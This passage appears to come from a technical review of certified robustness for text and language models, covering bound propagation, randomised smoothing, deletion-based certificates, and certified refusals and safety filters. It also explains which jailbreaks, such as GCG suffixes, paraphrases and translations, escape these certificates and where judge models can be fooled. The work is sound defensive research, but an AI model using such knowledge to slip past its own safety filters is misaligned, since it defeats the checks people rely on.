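The deepest transformer in the BuFFeT experiments had six layers, while a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters has 32. The certified changes are also small. Nearly all the proofs for text models let the attacker move one word's embedding, and the certified ball around it may contain few real words or none. When Shi and colleagues let two embeddings move in shorter texts, the average certified radius for a three-layer model on Yelp reviews fell from 0.072 to 0.035. Xu and colleagues' certified training allows six real word substitutions, but only on a classifier and with words from a fixed list.

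These proofs also assume a text of fixed length, so they don't cover GCG suffixes. Allowing for any possible suffix would probably make the ranges too wide to prove anything. The computation also grows with the length of the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) avoids this growth only for certain models that read text with a fixed-size memory, which transformers don't have.

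For a chat model, the verifier would also have to cover the whole reply. Each generated token is part of the input for the next, so uncertainty about the first token makes every later calculation uncertain. Certificates based on random sampling don't require analysing the model's layers, so they apply to much larger models, but they hold only with high probability.

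## What does randomised smoothing guarantee for text?

Bound propagation has to follow an input through every layer, but randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies only to this vote. A single run has no guarantee, and the underlying model may be as fragile as before.

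### The Gaussian case

The standard version adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, such as the pixels of an image. Suppose a noisy copy gets the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. No change shorter than r can then alter the vote, where r is a Euclidean distance that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write as

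$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because a small shift of the input leaves the cloud of noisy copies mostly where it was. With two classes, a shift of length s leaves the right answer with a probability of at least

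$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma\big)$$

whatever the model does. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75%, and a shift of 0.64 leaves 50%, where the vote could tie.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the defender counts votes and uses a lower confidence limit, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If all n copies get the same label, $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5 and two classes, this gives a radius of 0.75 after 100 runs, 1.23 after 1,000 and 1.60 after 10,000. A large radius therefore takes many runs, even when the votes are unanimous.

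### From pixels to tokens

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to tokens because they are discrete. A defender can add it to their embeddings, but the certificate then covers only small shifts of those vectors, which may not reach the embedding of any other word. Smoothing methods for text instead hide, replace or delete tokens at random.

Masking is the easiest to analyse. Suppose the text has N tokens, each noisy copy shows the model k of them, and the attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

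$$P_0 = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Such a copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the model's answer to it is the same too. The attack can change the probability of any answer by at most $1-P_0$, and the vote is safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-P_0)$$

Suppose a review has 20 tokens, each copy shows two of them, and 90% of copies get the right label while 10% get the wrong one. If four tokens are replaced, the right-hand side is 0.74, which is below the gap of 0.8, so the label is certified. If five are replaced, it is 0.89 and the proof fails. The model has to work from a small part of the text because, if each copy showed ten tokens, a single replaced token would appear in half the copies and the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

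Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to a chat model's refusals. They keep the system prompt intact, hide random tokens of the user's request, and train the model to judge requests from fragments. Their published condition for certifying a refusal, $p_A - p_B > 1-2P_0$, is too weak. Suppose the model refuses 60% of the masked copies, and each copy shows half of the tokens. By changing one token, an attacker could switch up to half of all copies from refusal to compliance, leaving as few as 10% refusals. The condition would still certify the refusal, because here it requires only a gap above zero. This flaw affects any certified radius computed from the condition, but not their reported drop in the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

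The kind of noise determines which attacks a certificate can cover:

| Noise | Changes covered | Changes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on images or embeddings | Small shifts of the vectors | Most changes of a word |
| Masking, or replacement with synonyms | Up to r replaced words | Added or removed words |
| Random replacement of tokens at the end | Up to r tokens added at the end | Changes inside the text |
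| Deletion | Up to r insertions, deletions and replacements in any mix | Larger rewrites |

### AdaptDel and edits of any kind

Deletion noise covers the widest range of attacks because it can turn texts of different lengths into the same fragment. If an attacker inserts a word and the noise deletes it, the model receives the same input as it would have without the insertion.

Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability p. After r replacements, the right answer's probability is still at least about

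$$p_A - 1 + p^r$$

With p = 0.9 and $p_A$ = 0.98, the predicted class is guaranteed a probability of at least 51% after six word replacements and at least 46% after seven. Insertions lower this bound slightly less, and deletions far less. In a task with two classes, the certified radius cannot exceed the largest r for which $p^r$ is above one half, however confident the model is. That limit is 6 edits when the noise deletes 90% of the words, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%.

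Earlier work deleted the same share of words from every text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share from longer texts, which usually contain more redundant evidence. For film reviews, the deletion rate is 90% up to about 230 words. Above that length, the rate rises so that around 23 words remain, and a 460-word review loses 95% of its words. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of remaining words for each range of text lengths. Varying the rate complicates the proof, because inserting a word can now change the deletion rate, but the certificate still holds with 95% confidence.

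The base model is RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Each certificate requires 5,000 runs of the model, which take two to four seconds in total on one A100 GPU. The table gives clean accuracy and, in brackets, the average certified number of word edits, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| | No smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 69.3% | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
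| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

Huang and colleagues report a 0 to 2% loss of clean accuracy for AdaptDel, but this is relative to other smoothed models. Compared with the ordinary model, AdaptDel loses 12 points on Yelp. It loses almost nothing on spam, presumably because a tenth of a spam email is usually enough to recognise it. A Yelp review's star rating can depend on a single phrase, which the noise will usually delete.

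The paper's main result is that the median certified set contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than before. The improvement is less impressive than this figure suggests, because a single edit to a 200-word email already allows around 10 million versions, so each further edit adds about seven orders of magnitude. For the spam filter, the gain is roughly seven more edits on average.

Smoothing also did well against some real attacks. The synonym attack TextFooler cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained spam filter from 97% to 51%, but cut that of the smoothed model AdaptDel only from 96% to 94%. On film reviews, it cut accuracy from 94% to 10% with adversarial training and from 86% to 48.5% with AdaptDel. The adversarially trained model did better on film reviews against two attacks that can also insert words, with accuracy of about 73% compared with about 66% for AdaptDel.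 These tests used 200 texts per task and counted an attack as failed if it ran out of time, which favours smoothed models because each query to them takes many runs.

### Language models and images

Three recent methods extend smoothing to larger models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) certifies a language model's answers against word substitutions. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) protects a safety filter that judges a text and an image together. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu et al., 2025) certifies refusals by a chat model that accepts images.

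| | CluCERT | Hybrid smoothing | Vision-language smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT-3.5 | LLaVA-Guard | LLaVA 1.6 |
| Task | Sentiment, news topics, maths problems | Flagging unsafe pairs of text and image | Refusing harmful requests |
| Permitted changes | Replaced words | Tokens added at the end, plus a small change to the image | A small change to the image |
| Runs per input | 1,000 | 10,000 | Up to 10,000 |
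| Average certified change to the text | 1.6, 3.5 and 1.2 words | 3.1 tokens | None |
| Loss of clean accuracy | No baseline given | 6 to 9 points | Not reported |

CluCERT first uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then makes copies of the shortened text, hiding some words in each and filling the gaps with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed and takes a vote among the rest. The certified radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and one edit there might change which words the model keeps.

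The proof has two further problems. It assumes that a hidden word no longer affects the copy, but the method fills the gap with a synonym of that word, so an attacker's replacement still has an effect. The certificate also multiplies the possible damage by γ, the worst-case chance that the answer changes when a copy shows a replaced word. Wang and colleagues estimate γ from the model's behaviour on the clean text, assuming that the answer is roughly independent of which words are visible. An attacker would pick the words for which this assumption is false. The radii of 1 to 4 words are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

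Hybrid smoothing accounts for the fact that separate certificates for text and image don't add up to a joint one. Suppose a filter flags 90% of noisy copies, and a permitted change to either the text or the image can lower this by 30 points. Either change alone leaves a majority of 60%, but the two together could leave 30%. Delattre and colleagues derive the exact worst case for both changes at once, given only the share of copies that the filter flags.

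The experiments used memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together. The averages cover the 100 of the dataset's 400 memes for which at least one method could certify anything. With five or more added tokens, almost no certificates remained. One input took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU.

The modest loss of accuracy depends on corrupting only the added tokens. Smoothed accuracy was 94% in that case, with the weaker image noise, but fell to 34% when the method corrupted a quarter of all tokens. Restricting the noise this way requires locating the end of the genuine text, which a filter can't do if the attacker writes the whole message.

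The filter also flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) look unsafe. Such a low threshold makes flags easy to certify but could produce many false alarms. The reported accuracy starts at 100% without noise, apparently because the test contains only memes that the filter had already flagged, so the accuracy doesn't measure how the filter handles harmless memes.

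For a model that writes replies, the vote needs a fixed set of answers. Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to label each reply harmful or harmless, then certify the majority label. Using 100 runs instead of 10,000 roughly halved the certified radius and reduced certified accuracy by about 15%. The certificate covers the majority label and not any particular reply, so a system that shows the user one sampled reply could still show a harmful one.

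They also prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but the proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmless and harmful replies at the same rate. Suppose it labels every harmless reply correctly but also labels 30% of harmful replies harmless. If only 43% of a model's replies are harmless, the judge will label 60% of them harmless, and the method would certify the model even though most of its replies are harmful.

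### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that wrong answers can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already changed the input. A defender can reply that certified accuracy on labelled data still limits the total damage. If 80% of test inputs are both correct and certified at a given radius, an attacker confined to that radius can succeed on at most 20% of similar inputs, even though the defender can't tell which ones.

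The paper also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. This is true, but the knowledge helps only outside the certified radius, and the paper recommends showing certificates only to trusted users.

The mismatch between certified changes and real ones is harder to answer. An attacker can measure distance differently from the defender. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees safety against changing every value by only 0.012, while attacks usually allow 0.031. A rotated image may fall outside the certified set altogether. The best reply is to certify the changes that attackers make, which is possible only where those changes can be defined precisely. Certifying against edit distance is a step in that direction.

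Computing requirements are another obstacle. Exact methods need a lot of memory, and smoothing needs many runs, though these can happen in parallel. Seferis and colleagues needed about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 runs on four A100 GPUs and 2.8 seconds for 100, but 38 seconds for 1,000.

Finally, Cullen and colleagues expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about other defences. They consider the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and answer that false confidence could cancel it out. The paper has no data on how users of certified models behave, so it can't show whether this happens. The concern is a stronger reason to state which changes each certificate covers than to stop certifying models.

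### Which real attacks fall inside a certified set?

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that a classifier's output won't change if an attacker makes no more than a certain number of edits. A few misspelled words in a long spam email can fall within that limit. If a spam filter has a certificate for 12 edits and a spammer alters five words, the change can't alter the result of the filter's vote over randomly modified copies of the email. Most attacks on chat models involve many more edits.

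GCG typically appends about 20 tokens, far more than hybrid smoothing can cover. Deletion could cover 20 added words in principle, but it would have to delete at least 96.6% of the text, since $0.966^{20}$ is about one half. A 300-word email would keep about ten words, which may be enough to recognise spam, but a 15-word request would keep half a word on average. Flagging a text when only a small share of its copies looks unsafe would require less deletion but cause more false alarms. With Delattre and colleagues' threshold, deleting about 61% would be enough, and the 15-word request would keep about six words.

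A paraphrase, the kind of attack that also defeats much adversarial training, can replace most of the words in a request and so fall outside the certified radius. Increasing the radius wouldn't help, because changing a single word can reverse the right answer. In an example from Delattre and colleagues, replacing "love" with "hate" in a meme can change the filter's answer. A certificate that covered that edit would require the filter to give both versions the same answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for keeping the meaning the same.

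A translation is the extreme case because it may share no words with the original. The two texts then have a noisy copy in common only when deletion removes every word. The model may well recognise the harmful request in both languages, but the smoothing proof can't use that ability because it assumes nothing about how the model treats untested fragments.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that current guarantees apply mainly to the components that process images, and leave out most attacks on a model's instructions and safety behaviour. To cover paraphrases and translations, a certificate would need a perturbation set defined by meaning. If another language model is used to classify texts as equivalent in meaning, the proof is only as reliable as that model, which an attacker can also try to fool.
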